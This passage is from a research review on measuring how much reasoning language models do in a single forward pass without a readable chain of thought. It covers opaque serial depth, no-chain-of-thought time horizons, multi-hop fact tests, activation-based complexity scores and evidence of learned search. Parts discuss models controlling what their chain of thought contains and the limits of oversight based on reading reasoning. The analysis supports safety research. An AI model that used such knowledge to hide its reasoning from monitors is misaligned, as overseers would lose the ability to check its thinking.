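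The definition also counts some operations that hardly matter. The open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs two long normalization routines in each of its 61 layers. Together they add 12,200 levels, 100 per routine, but each routine works on only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights. Redwood Research calls this a flaw in the definition, because these routines can't do any dangerous reasoning. Kimi-K3, a less clear case, gets extra depth from a form of attention that updates a running state. Redwood Research finds this depth somewhat concerning, but probably less so than the same depth from ordinary layers.

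Depth doesn't measure how much a network computes in parallel, so Redwood Research suggests also tracking the total number of operations that AI models perform without exchanging readable text. This total is the more relevant limit for a parallel search like the Searcher's.

Among open models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters used per token, so a model that uses 16 times as many parameters per token is about twice as deep. If this continues, depth will double every three to four years. No open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000.

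### Loops and hidden thoughts

Other architectures can increase depth much faster. With *L* layers, *T* tokens, a width of *D* and *N* steps of hidden reasoning, Brown-Cohen and colleagues find that it grows roughly as follows:

| Architecture | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | *L* × (log *T* + log *D*) |
| Recurrent network | (*L* + *T*) × log *D* |
| Latent reasoning | *L* × *N* × (log *T* + log *D*) |
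| Unreadable memory that persists between conversations | no limit in terms of *L*, *T* and *D* |

A recurrent network passes a hidden state from one token to the next, so an unreadable path of computation can run through the entire text. A model with latent reasoning works through intermediate steps without writing them out as text. COCONUT, an experimental system from Meta, feeds its final hidden state directly back in as the next input. If the 60-layer model above took 1,000 such steps before answering, its depth would rise from 5,160 to about 5.2 million.

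Some models keep a running state but gain much less depth. Mamba usually processes text one token after another, but a parallel computation gives the same result with only moderately more depth than a transformer needs. Since the definition counts only the shallowest circuit, the order in which the computer does the work doesn't matter. Text diffusion models, which write many tokens at once and then revise them, are also shallow if each draft consists only of ordinary tokens. Redwood Research suspects that people would still find such drafts harder to follow than a chain of thought.

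A looped transformer runs some or all of its layers several times before it produces a token. Running 60 layers twice gives about the same depth as 120 different layers, with half the weights. A looped model is therefore not always deeper than an ordinary one, but it can be far deeper if it loops many times.

A model that runs only a few loops per token can still have a large depth. Some looped designs save memory by letting later loops overwrite the results that earlier loops stored, so information can return to the early layers without passing through a token. Suppose a model runs ten loops per token but has only five slots for results. The sixth loop overwrites the first loop's slot, so the first loop for the next token reads the sixth loop's result. This can happen again at every later token, so the depth grows with the length of the text, even if the tokens are meaningless filler.

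### Thirty minutes without a chain of thought

To measure what models do in one pass, researchers tell them to answer immediately and check that the models produced no hidden reasoning tokens. They also estimate how long people need to solve each problem. The no-CoT time horizon is the human solving time at which a model's success rate falls to 50%.

In *Think Fast* (June 2026), researchers estimated a horizon of 3 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with a 95% interval from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. Until then, horizons had doubled about once a year. According to their follow-up, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, they had expected models to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

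OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test by the UK AI Security Institute on problems from mathematics competitions. Astra's horizon was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. At one doubling per year, this increase would have taken about three years. The institute had limited time for testing and cautions that the figure may be too high, because Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also found that Astra can do many more tasks than earlier models with its reasoning switched off. Some of these tasks require the model to answer immediately with a number, so it can't reason within the answer instead.

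The *Think Fast* researchers had more trouble getting a figure for Astra, because it solved at least 98% of the problems in 10 of their 37 tests. Their method fits a curve of the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*a*),

where *t* is the time people need, *h* is the horizon and *a* describes how quickly success declines. On the 31 tests with short answers, the best fit was a horizon of 2.5 hours with *a* = 0.276. This curve is so flat that it predicts success on a third of all problems that take people 32 hours, which is hard to believe for a model that answers at once.

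They therefore added ten imaginary tests, with problems that take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. They also tried leaving out the tests that Astra nearly always passes:

| Tests used | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|
| All 31 tests with short answers | 2.5 hours |
| The same tests plus ten imaginary ones | 18.7 minutes |
| Only tests on which Astra's results vary | 9.2 minutes |
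| Competition mathematics (UK AI Security Institute) | 30.9 minutes |

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the horizon between 8 minutes and 1 hour, most likely between 15 and 40 minutes. A reader objected that the upper limit comes almost entirely from the imaginary failures. The reader thought Astra might well solve half of a new set of problems that take people 2 to 4 hours, and would conclude only that the horizon, if the idea still makes sense, is probably above 8 minutes.

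The pooled figure also leaves out large differences between tasks. The researchers could estimate separate horizons for 16 tests, and these horizons range from 15 seconds to 2.6 hours. Half are under 3 minutes.

### Chains of facts and sums

Rohan Subramani tested Astra and Sol on questions that require several facts in a row. One group of questions asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one whose name a certain airport bears, and the questions differ in how they identify the airport:

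| Starting point | Steps to the answer | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The last national capital down the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20% | 0% |

The last added step, which replaces "Ulm" with "Einstein's birthplace", requires only one more well-known fact, but Astra's success rate falls from 62% to 20%. The model almost certainly knows where Einstein was born, so it more likely can't fit another step into one forward pass. Subramani puts Astra's limit at four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two or three. The study is small, with 24 questions and 20 to 50 attempts on most of them.

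Subramani says that people who know the facts could answer these questions in under two minutes. Astra often fails them, yet it solves half of the mathematics problems that take people half an hour. The time a person needs therefore can't be converted into a number of reasoning steps. The kind of step matters too, since Astra made no errors on a *Think Fast* lookup test with chains of up to ten steps.

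Another researcher generated random chains of arithmetic, in which each line changes one of a few variables and the model has to give the final value. Astra managed chains about four times as long as Sol did. But on some long, simple chains, Astra could predict the result without doing every step, because patterns such as repeated division make some results much more common than others. The researcher then switched to operations that can produce any value, such as addition and swapping variables. All the models did worse, and Astra's lead shrank to a factor of about three.

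### Why did Astra improve so much?

OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the computation graphs of its frontier models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's in depth. Redwood Research points out that the models between GPT-4 and Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors. Some press reports suggest Astra is a looped transformer, but OpenAI hasn't published its architecture.

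Subramani leans towards looping as the explanation. An ordinary network may store a fact in an early layer but need it only in a later one, after the pass has gone through the layer that stores it. A looped network runs the same layers again, which gives it another chance to retrieve the fact. Two networks of equal depth could then differ greatly in how many facts they can chain together, so a limit on depth would be less reassuring than it sounds.

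OpenAI's explanation, according to Subramani, is that Astra is simply more intelligent. The company denies that recurrence or training against the chain of thought is responsible. Astra also became better at controlling what its chain of thought contains as it became better at answering without one, and OpenAI is quite confident that the architecture doesn't explain this improvement in control. Subramani objects that greater intelligence is not a mechanism, and that something specific must allow the extra hidden steps. That mechanism needn't be recurrence, since researchers have trained models to do in one forward pass what previously took several written steps, which makes better use of the existing layers without adding depth.

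Subramani first suspected contamination. It can't explain the results on newly written questions or randomly generated arithmetic, though it could still have raised the 30.9-minute figure. The increase in steps is much smaller than the increase in minutes. One might expect a network two or three times as deep to handle about four or five steps instead of two or three, or arithmetic chains about three times as long. A moderate increase in depth, with or without loops, could account for much of the improvement on chains, while the ninefold increase in minutes may partly reflect broader mathematical knowledge.

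### A lookup table of small circuits

Some researchers think language models succeed mainly by retrieval. The simplest version of the theory in *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) is that a model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contain sufficiently similar tasks. If so, the rarity of a task should predict a model's success better than it predicts a person's. A suitable test would be "chmess", a version of chess with slightly different rules.

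A more detailed proposal from 2026 treats a language model as a huge lookup table that contains small circuits instead of answers. In each forward pass, the network quickly recognizes features of the problem. These features select a few circuits, which run for as long as the layers allow and produce a token, and the next pass continues from there. This is a form of amortized optimization, because training found the circuits in advance. The proposal would explain how models can be so capable without relentlessly pursuing goals, and why they often seem to try one strategy after another instead of learning in detail from each failure.

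If this view is correct, making a model safe might only require finding and removing the bad circuits, since each one is too shallow to scheme. The proposal includes a guess, which it describes as extremely speculative, that a model with a trillion parameters contains fewer than a quadrillion circuits. Critics replied that simple parts can add up to something quite different, since logic gates are even simpler than these circuits and can be combined into any program. A long chain of thought could likewise turn many shallow circuits into a deep search, and the proposal describes its treatment of this problem as its least developed part.

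The author also argues that a token carries only about ten bits. A search that continues over several passes would have to squeeze its intermediate results through this narrow channel. Several readers objected that attention carries far more. When a model processes a new token, each layer can read internal results from all the earlier ones. In the 60-layer model above, with 16 bits per activation, the main stream at a single token position holds

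60 × 8,192 × 16 ≈ 7.9 million bits.

Much of this is redundant, but it is still far more than ten bits. The objection is correct about memory, but it doesn't remove the limit on depth. A conclusion the network reaches in an early layer remains available to later layers at every following token, but one it reaches in the last layer still has to pass through the token, which carries about ten bits.

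Astra's results weaken any version of the proposal that puts the limit at two or three steps, and they show that the limit can rise considerably from one model to the next. They don't refute the proposal itself, because a chain of five facts is still short.

### Search or retrieval?

A long time horizon doesn't show that a model searches. Suppose a person needs one minute to score a candidate under *f*. Finding the best of 1,024 takes about 17 hours, so correct answers would give both the Searcher and the Table a horizon of at least 17 hours. The Shortcut's horizon would depend on whom the researchers timed. Scoring every candidate under *g* also takes 17 hours, but a person who notices that the answer is the input's own number needs only a few seconds.

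Human times also include time spent reading. Astra's longest measurable horizon, 2.6 hours, is for a test of spotting sabotage in records of another model's actions. A person has to read such a record piece by piece, but a forward pass processes all of it at once, and recognizing a suspicious action in it may require little or no search.

Astra does much worse on puzzles that people usually solve by trying possibilities and backtracking. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, it solved 31% of the sudokus and 15% of the KenKen puzzles, which combine a similar grid with arithmetic. Its time horizons were 1.5 minutes for sudoku and 15 seconds for KenKen. This suggests that one forward pass allows little search in which each attempt depends on the last, as one would expect from a limit on serial depth.

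Other results are harder to interpret. On ARC-AGI-2, where the solver must work out a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case, accuracy rose from 1% for GPT-5.5 to 55% for Astra. On chess puzzles, it rose from 34% to 78%. Astra may compare many possible rules or moves in parallel, or it may recognize the right one directly, as AlphaGo's policy network can with Go moves.

An experiment with filler tokens shows that parallel computation matters. The researchers added a meaningless count, "1, 2, 3...", to the end of each question. With 500 extra numbers, Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics rose by 12 percentage points from a baseline of 77%. The extra tokens add almost no serial depth. Redwood Research's formula shows that going from 100 to 600 tokens raises the 60-layer model's depth only from 4,560 to 4,740. But the extra tokens give the network more positions at which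 to calculate. It could use them to score different candidates side by side, as a transformer version of the Searcher would, or to work on separate parts of a single calculation without comparing anything. Both would raise accuracy, so the scores alone don't show which happened.

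## Can the work done in a step be read from activations?

Opaque serial depth is the same for every token a model produces, but activations differ from token to token, so they might show how much of that depth the model uses each time. Next-token loss, which is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability, is a simpler indicator, but Herrmann, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2025) explain in *Measuring In-Context Computation Complexity via Hidden State Prediction* why it is a poor one. Loss is high on a random sequence, though no computation could lower it, and low on a memorized text, which takes almost no computation to predict. An intermediate loss could come from complicated structure or from a mixture of easy and random tokens.

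### Predicting hidden states

Herrmann and colleagues instead measure how well a model can predict its own hidden states, the activations that one layer passes to the next. They insert an extra layer, called PHi for "prediction of hidden states", between the lower and upper parts of a network. At each token *t*, four things happen:

1. The lower layers produce a hidden state *h*ₜ.
2. An encoder turns *h*ₜ into a probability distribution *q* and draws a code *z*ₜ from it at random.
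3. A small predictor, which has access only to the earlier codes, produces its own distribution *p* for *z*ₜ.
4. A decoder rebuilds the hidden state from *z*ₜ, and the upper layers use the rebuilt states to predict the next token.

The token's score is the KL divergence between the two distributions:

score(*t*) = KL( *q*(*z*ₜ | *h*ₜ) ‖ *p*(*z*ₜ | *z*₁, …, *z*ₜ₋₁) ).

Suppose the code is a single number. The predictor's distribution has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while the encoder's has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The score is 2.3 nats, or 3.3 bits. It would be zero if the two distributions were the same.

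Training minimizes the sum of this score and the next-token loss, an approach called an information bottleneck. The network therefore learns to pass on unpredictable information only if it helps predict later tokens.

In one experiment, Herrmann and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer and a small recurrent network on four tasks. Two of the tasks used automata, small machines that move at random between a few states and emit a token with each move.

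| Source of the text | Next-token loss | Hidden-state score |
|---|---|---|
| Ten memorized sequences | low | low |
| Ten memorized automata | low | low |
| A new automaton each time | intermediate | high |
| Random tokens | highest | low |

Only the third task requires the model to work out unfamiliar rules from the text in front of it. More complicated automata also led to higher scores. An automaton with 8 states, 16 possible moves and 8 tokens takes 144 bits to describe (9 for each move), plus a few to specify which tokens it uses. Across 1,000 new automata, description length had a correlation of 0.37 with the average score after controlling for next-token loss (95% interval 0.32 to 0.43).

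The evidence from an existing language model is weaker. Herrmann and colleagues inserted the extra layer at various depths in Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, without changing the original weights. In the lower layers, it blocked so much information that the model's predictions got worse. When it was inserted after layers 18 to 24, unfamiliar stories and private code scored higher than software licences, multiplication tables and shuffled words. But the researchers focused on these layers partly because the texts' scores differed most there. The correlation between the scores and the difficulty of mathematics problems was only 0.079, so difficulty accounted for less than 1% of the variation in scores.

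The researchers also had the model write several solutions to each school mathematics problem and paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. The solution with the higher hidden-state score was correct more often than chance, but the solution with the lower next-token loss was correct in 71% of pairs. On a harder set of problems, the solution with the lower loss was correct only about 52% of the time, while correct solutions still tended to have higher hidden-state scores.

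One problem with the score is that it rises even when the model only has to store a string. If a random string appears twice, the code has to carry the first copy forward so that the model can predict the second. Herrmann and colleagues compare their measure to sophistication, the length of the structured part of a description, but leave the exact relation open.

### The trouble with deterministic networks

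The random draw in the second step avoids a general problem with measuring information inside a network. Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. In a deterministic network, the input determines each layer's activations, so the mutual information between them equals the entropy of the activations. This is already as high as possible in a machine that only copies its input. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) states that with common activation functions, the true mutual information is constant for discrete inputs and infinite for continuous ones.

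To get a more informative number, researchers often divide the range of each activation into bins and treat all values in a bin as equal, but the result then depends on the bins. Suppose eight equally likely inputs give a unit the activations 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95. The unit carries 1 bit about the input with bins of width 0.5 and 3 bits with bins of width 0.1. Multiplying the unit's activations by ten and dividing the weights applied to them by ten doesn't change the function the network computes, but it raises the estimate with the wider bins from 1 bit to 3.

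In *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a real network seems to compress its input more when the bins adapt to the activations than when they are fixed. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that other researchers have proved that the binned estimate measures how the activations cluster, which may be worth knowing but isn't the mutual information. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) calls estimating mutual information in deterministic networks "problematic, if not futile".

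*Information Bottleneck* (2021) proposes studying networks whose activations have so few possible values that researchers can calculate the information exactly. Another solution is to make noise part of the network, as hidden-state prediction does. The score is then finite, but the amount of noise depends on training. If training put more weight on the next-token loss, the same model could get a different number of bits for the same text.

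The problem also affected a research sprint that Wentworth supervised. Wentworth had asked for a precise version of the argument that training tends to find networks that compress their data. One team tried to define when two networks do the same thing internally, much as two methods for solving a Rubik's cube can be the same except for which face comes first. For any pair of layers, they calculated

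information ratio = mutual information / joint entropy,

which is 1 if each layer's activations determine the other's.

The team trained 20 networks to return the first of five input bits, and 20 more to return a random but fixed bit for each of the 32 possible inputs. They expected the networks in the second group to resemble each other more, because there are many ways to copy a bit but perhaps only one way to memorize a table. The second group seemed to keep and share slightly more information, but the graphs were too messy to support a conclusion. An average of the ratios over all pairs of layers wasn't even highest when they compared a network with itself.

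The team doubted the experiment more than the theory. They had used arbitrary criteria for when two activations counted as equal and when a network had finished training. They also hadn't decided in advance what each result would mean. They thought they had tested a proxy for their theory with a proxy for its prediction. The ratio also has a more basic flaw. Any two layers that keep all five input bits get a ratio of 1, even if one layer belongs to a network that searches and the other to one that copies.

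### Comparing a model with a shortcut

*Multiple Token Divergence* (Herrmann, Alcaide and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to the work on hidden-state prediction, describes the earlier method as invasive and potentially unstable. Its replacement uses a small extra module, called a prediction head, that some language models have for guessing a later token with little compute. The new score is the KL divergence of the full model's prediction from the head's prediction for the same token. If a single transformer block can predict the whole network's output, the network probably isn't doing much complicated work.

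The head has access to the model's hidden state from the previous token. It also needs access to the latest token, because otherwise the score mixes new information with computation, which was the main problem with the original score. Without the latest token, the memorized automata scored high, although the model only had to recognize which of the ten it was dealing with. When the head had access to the latest token, only the new automata scored high, and copied strings scored low.

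The correlation with the complexity of automata rose to 0.52. The correlation with the difficulty of mathematics problems was 0.18 in MiMo-7B, a model with a built-in head. But the relation to correctness reversed. When Herrmann and colleagues paired correct and incorrect solutions by the same model, the correct one had the lower score 67% of the time. They suggest that some models tend to oversimplify their reasoning and others to overcomplicate it. If so, a high score could be a good sign in one model and a bad sign in another.

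The score also depends on the head. A very capable head brings the score close to zero, while a very weak one makes it little more informative than the next-token loss. The researchers found similar results with several sizes of head. They warn that the score may count a simple pattern as effort if the head is too small to learn that pattern.

### Which layers matter?

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured what each layer adds to the residual stream, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B on school mathematics problems. Relative to the size of the stream, these additions were fairly large in the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle, and grew again only in the last few layers. Up to about the middle, most layers tended to cancel part of what was already in the stream, and after that they tended to strengthen it.

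Csordás and colleagues then skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the outputs of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on later layers, and almost none on how the model processed later tokens. But it affected the prediction of the current token about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. They conclude that the second half mostly refines the probabilities of the next token, without producing intermediate results that other layers build on.

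Another intervention replaced the activations of one input token at one layer with an average from other texts. This shows up to which layer the model uses that token. In an arithmetic problem, every number mattered until about the middle of the network. If the model had solved the problem step by step, the later numbers should have mattered for more layers than the earlier ones.

To compare many problems, they calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's importance *e*:

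*d* = sum of (*l* × *e*ₗ) / sum of *e*ₗ.

In a network with four layers of importance 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is 20/10 = 2. If all four layers were equally important, it would be 2.5. The score did not rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of facts needed to answer a question.

They also trained linear maps to predict the activations of Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48 layers, from those of the 28-layer Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the larger model spread the same work over more layers. This pattern may not be inevitable, because models they trained from scratch on mathematics did use more depth for later steps, especially one that reused the same layers, like the looped transformers described earlier.

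In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) found a similar pattern in Qwen 2.5 models with 28 to 64 layers. The share of layers that did more than refine the prediction hardly changed with model size or task difficulty. Training models to write long chains of thought didn't raise it either. This would mean that such models reason better because they use more steps, rather than because they do more in each.

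Part of Hu and colleagues' evidence comes from the logit lens, which applies a network's final output step to an earlier layer to get the prediction the network would make if it stopped there. They located the start of the refinement phase in three ways. For Qwen 2.5 14B on competition mathematics, the three methods gave layers 30, 42 and 45 out of 48. In one small model, a logit-lens measure put the start at layer 20 for everyday language, layer 1 for school mathematics and layer 24 for competition mathematics. They acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable.

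Later layers appear more important when layers are removed altogether. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports that early layers matter most for retrieval and for assigning probabilities to given text, while middle and late layers are essential for reasoning and for generating text. A layer's apparent importance therefore depends on the task and the scoring method.

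### One answer, one forward pass

Averages over many tokens could hide a few tokens that need unusually many layers. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* by studying questions with a one-token answer. The questions are about stories that describe a chain of 2 to 10 family relations. For example, Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth, so Elizabeth is Michael's daughter.

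In several of the larger models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the right answer appeared in the logit lens several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference. Curth and colleagues also changed one relation in a story, then restored the original activations at a single token and layer. If this brings back the original answer, information about the relation was still at that token and layer. In longer stories, this information generally began to move to other tokens at an earlier layer, which left more layers for combining it.

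After full training on this task, GPT-2 and Pythia models reached the answers to harder stories in later layers, which is clearer evidence that they used more depth when the task required it. They did worse on stories longer than those in training, perhaps because they were already using all their layers. The study partly contradicts Csordás and colleagues and Hu and colleagues, but also shows a limit of the logit lens. For the longest stories, Phi-4-Reasoning reached up to 50% accuracy at intermediate layers and only 10% at the last layer. Curth and colleagues suspect the model was partly following a different answer format, so changes in the last layers may not be further reasoning.

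### How late a prediction settles

*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses the logit lens to score individual tokens. It compares each layer's prediction with the final one using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint and ranges from 0 to 1 bit. The paper counts a prediction as settled at the first layer where the divergence is 0.5 or less. If that layer is in roughly the last 15% (layer 31 or later in a 36-layer model), the token is called a deep-thinking token.

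In one answer by GPT-OSS-120B, words such as "and" and "is" settled early, while tokens after an equals sign settled late. The answer "13" also settled late when it first appeared, but earlier when the model repeated it.

The threshold is quite loose. If the final prediction is certain, an earlier layer counts as settled once it gives the same token a probability of about 30%. Later changes also don't affect the score. If a network favours one answer early on, switches to another, then returns to the first, Chen and colleagues' score would still count the token as settled from the start, even though this pattern looks more like search than steady progress towards an answer does.

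The score was tested on eight model settings and four sets of difficult questions, with the written solutions sorted into five groups by their share of deep-thinking tokens. The average correlation between this share and accuracy was 0.69, compared with 0.61 for the best confidence measure and −0.59 for solution length. In a single setting, a correlation this large could easily be due to chance, because it is calculated from only five averages. But the correlation was positive in 30 of the 32 combinations of model setting and question set, which is hard to explain by chance.

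Chen and colleagues also used the score to choose which solutions to keep. They had models start 48 solutions, kept the half with the most deep-thinking tokens among their first 50 tokens, and took a majority vote among those. This was at least as accurate as a vote among all 48 and used about half as many tokens.

*Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (Yauw, Kou and Yang, 2026) objects that late settling marks too many tokens and confuses depth with relevance to the answer. Yauw and colleagues looked for tokens whose hidden states carried unusually much information about the correct answer. Between 63% and 94% of these tokens settled late, depending on the model and task, but on average they made up only 1% to 10% of the late-settling tokens in a solution. Most late changes therefore had no detectable connection to the correct answer. This comparison relies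 on another estimate of information, with a width setting that they had to choose separately for each architecture.

How late predictions settle also depends on the model. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) compared six open models and found that tokens settle late in most of them. Some of this variation may come from how models encode predictions. Curth and colleagues found that the depth at which answers first take a form the logit lens can read varies widely between model families.

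### What the scores give three of the four machines

Suppose we build the Searcher, the Table and the Wasteful Shortcut as networks with 40 layers. The Searcher scores all 1,024 candidates side by side in the first 30 layers, then compares them in pairs in the last ten, so that each layer halves the number that remain. The Wasteful Shortcut copies its input in the first layer and uses the others to calculate scores that it discards. The Table looks up its answer in one layer. With random inputs, they would get roughly these results:

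| Score | Searcher | Table | Wasteful Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state prediction | 10 bits | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| Divergence from a small head | 10 bits | 10 bits | 0 bits |
| Layer at which the answer settles | 39 | the lookup layer | 1 |
| Layers that affect the answer | 40 | 1 | 1 |

Hidden-state prediction measures new information. Nobody can predict the next input from earlier ones, so each machine's code has to contain about 10 bits, which encode either the input or the answer. Training would remove the Wasteful Shortcut's discarded scores from the code, because they don't help to predict anything.

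For the second row, we assume that the head can copy a number but can't store 1,024 answers. It predicts the Wasteful Shortcut's answers perfectly but can only guess those of the Searcher and the Table. If the head had room for all the answers, the Searcher and the Table would both score zero. The score compares only predictions, so, like the behavioural tests, it can't distinguish the Searcher from the Table. It shows that a particular shortcut fails, which could be because the answer takes a search or because it takes more storage than the head has.

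The settling layer measures how late the answer changes. The divergence from the Searcher's final answer is 0.55 bits when four equally likely candidates remain and 0.31 bits when two remain, so its answer settles at layer 39. But if the Wasteful Shortcut copied its input in the last layer instead of the first, its answer would settle at layer 40. So would the Table's answer if its lookup happened in the last layer. The score therefore depends on where the answer becomes readable, and it can rise without the machine doing any more work.

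Skipping layers is the only one of these methods that reliably separates the Searcher from both other machines, if one measures the effect on the current answer. It doesn't separate the Table from the Wasteful Shortcut, because each needs only one layer. The depth score of Csordás and colleagues uses effects on later tokens, and these machines have none because they treat each input separately. Even the number of layers that affect the current answer measures necessary computation rather than search. A chain of 40 hashes would also need all 40 layers. A Searcher with 2,048 candidates would do twice as many evaluations but need only one more layer.

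## Do the measures detect search in networks shown to plan?

We know how the Searcher and the Table work, so we can say what a measure should give for each. To check a measure on trained networks, researchers must first establish by other means how those networks work, and they have nearly done this for a few small ones. Most of the evidence shows that a network represents a future move, or that changing this representation changes what the network does. To show that the network searches, researchers would also have to find that it generates several options, scores them and selects one.

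### Gradient descent inside a forward pass

A language model can often learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although its weights don't change. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proposed that transformers do this by training a small model inside their activations, with roughly one step of gradient descent per layer. In the main experiments, each prompt contained ten examples of a new random linear rule, and the transformer had to predict the output for one more input.

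A version with single numbers shows how this works. Suppose that the input 1 gives the output 2, the input 2 gives 4, and the question is what 3 gives. The small model is output = *W* × input, and *W* starts at zero. One step of gradient descent on the squared error changes *W* to the learning rate times the average of input × output, which is 5 here. With a learning rate of 0.4, *W* becomes 2 and the prediction is 6. An attention layer can get the same number without ever writing down *W*, by weighting each example's output by how well its input matches the new one:

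prediction = (0.4/2) × (2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)) = 0.2 × 30 = 6.

The researchers trained a single attention layer on such tasks without the softmax, which normally turns attention scores into positive weights that add up to 1. On 10,000 new tasks, the layer's predictions almost exactly matched those of one gradient step. The researchers also rescaled the trained weights and averaged them with weights they had built by hand to perform gradient descent, and the error stayed the same. This result is better evidence of gradient descent than matching predictions, which two different algorithms could also produce.

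The match is less direct for deeper networks. These did better than ordinary gradient descent, and the researchers could reproduce their behaviour only with a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step. For a five-layer network, this variant had ten additional parameters. *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation* objects that so many free parameters make a good fit easier to find, and that networks with an ordinary softmax never matched gradient descent exactly. It also argues that the single-layer result is less surprising than it sounds, because one gradient step on a linear model is itself a linear operation.

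Language models may not use gradient descent to learn from examples in a prompt. If a prompt lists several countries with their capitals and then asks about Germany, the model has already learned in training that the answer is Berlin, so the examples mainly show which kind of answer to give. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) argues that claims that in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent are too strong for real models, partly because the order of the examples affects the models' answers. A gradient step that uses all the examples at once adds up their contributions, so the order can't matter. This argument is weaker against a version of gradient descent that processes the examples one after another.

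In 2023, von Oswald and colleagues extended the theory to transformers that learn to predict the next observation in a sequence. To perform gradient descent on such a sequence, a transformer's early layers would have to combine each observation with the one before it. They could recover the previous observation almost perfectly from the first layer's output in trained networks with ordinary softmax attention. This confirms a prediction of the theory, but many other methods of learning from a sequence would need the same step.

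For a full language model, the evidence is weaker still. *Interpreting In-Context Learning in Language Models*, an informal blog post, describes a test of Llama 3 8B on 100 prompts, each containing 25 examples of a nonlinear formula. On about half of the prompts, the model predicted the next output better than all the standard regression methods in the comparison. The post presents this as a hint of internal optimization. But on the other prompts, the model did about as well as a method that averages the outputs of the most similar examples, which requires no optimization and which a single attention layer could do.

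### Does it count as mesa-optimization?

Von Oswald and colleagues call their trained transformers mesa-optimizers, meaning trained models that are themselves optimizers. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, disagree that this is the important case, because fitting a line to the examples in a prompt isn't agentic behaviour. The two groups disagree mainly about which computations the term should cover, and hardly at all about what the networks compute.

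Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires a search through a space of options. Gradient descent improves a single *W* without trying alternatives, and *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) lists it among the processes that not everyone counts as search. In the one-layer case, the whole process reduces to a weighted sum. The objective is only to fit a formula to the numbers in the prompt, which is harmless in itself. The narrower definition seems more helpful for someone worried about a model that pursues its own aims in the world, but in-context regression is still a valuable test case for measuring computation because researchers know what the layers do.

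Even here, the number of optimization steps has no fixed meaning. Von Oswald and colleagues designed a single layer that finds the best-fitting linear model, which would take infinitely many of their linear attention layers. A commenter on *Clarifying mesa-optimization* mentions a 12-layer transformer whose predictions closely matched those of a small neural network after 5,000 steps of gradient descent. Twelve layers can't perform 5,000 steps in sequence, so the transformer must have reached its predictions another way.

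### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that explores a tree of moves, guided by a neural network. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network without the tree in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). The network is a 15-layer transformer that chooses a move in one forward pass, and it still has a rating of over 2,600 on the chess site Lichess. It treats each of the 64 squares like a token, so researchers can look for information about a move at the squares involved.

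"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" starts with 900,000 puzzles and keeps 22,500 that Leela solves but a weaker version doesn't. In one of these, White sacrifices a knight, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate. If Leela looks ahead, it should already represent the rook's move when it chooses the knight move.

Three experiments suggest that it does. In the first, the researchers replaced the activations at one square with those from a slightly different position. Doing this in layer 10 at the destination of White's second move (the rook's, in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most important other square, excluding the destination of the first move and the square where the two positions differed, had an average effect of only 0.55.

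The second experiment concerned an attention head in layer 12 that often passes information from the later move's destination square to the first move's. Setting only the weight between these two squares to zero, out of the head's 4,096 attention weights, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, which would bring a probability of 50% below 18%. In the third experiment, a simple classifier predicted White's second move from Leela's activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

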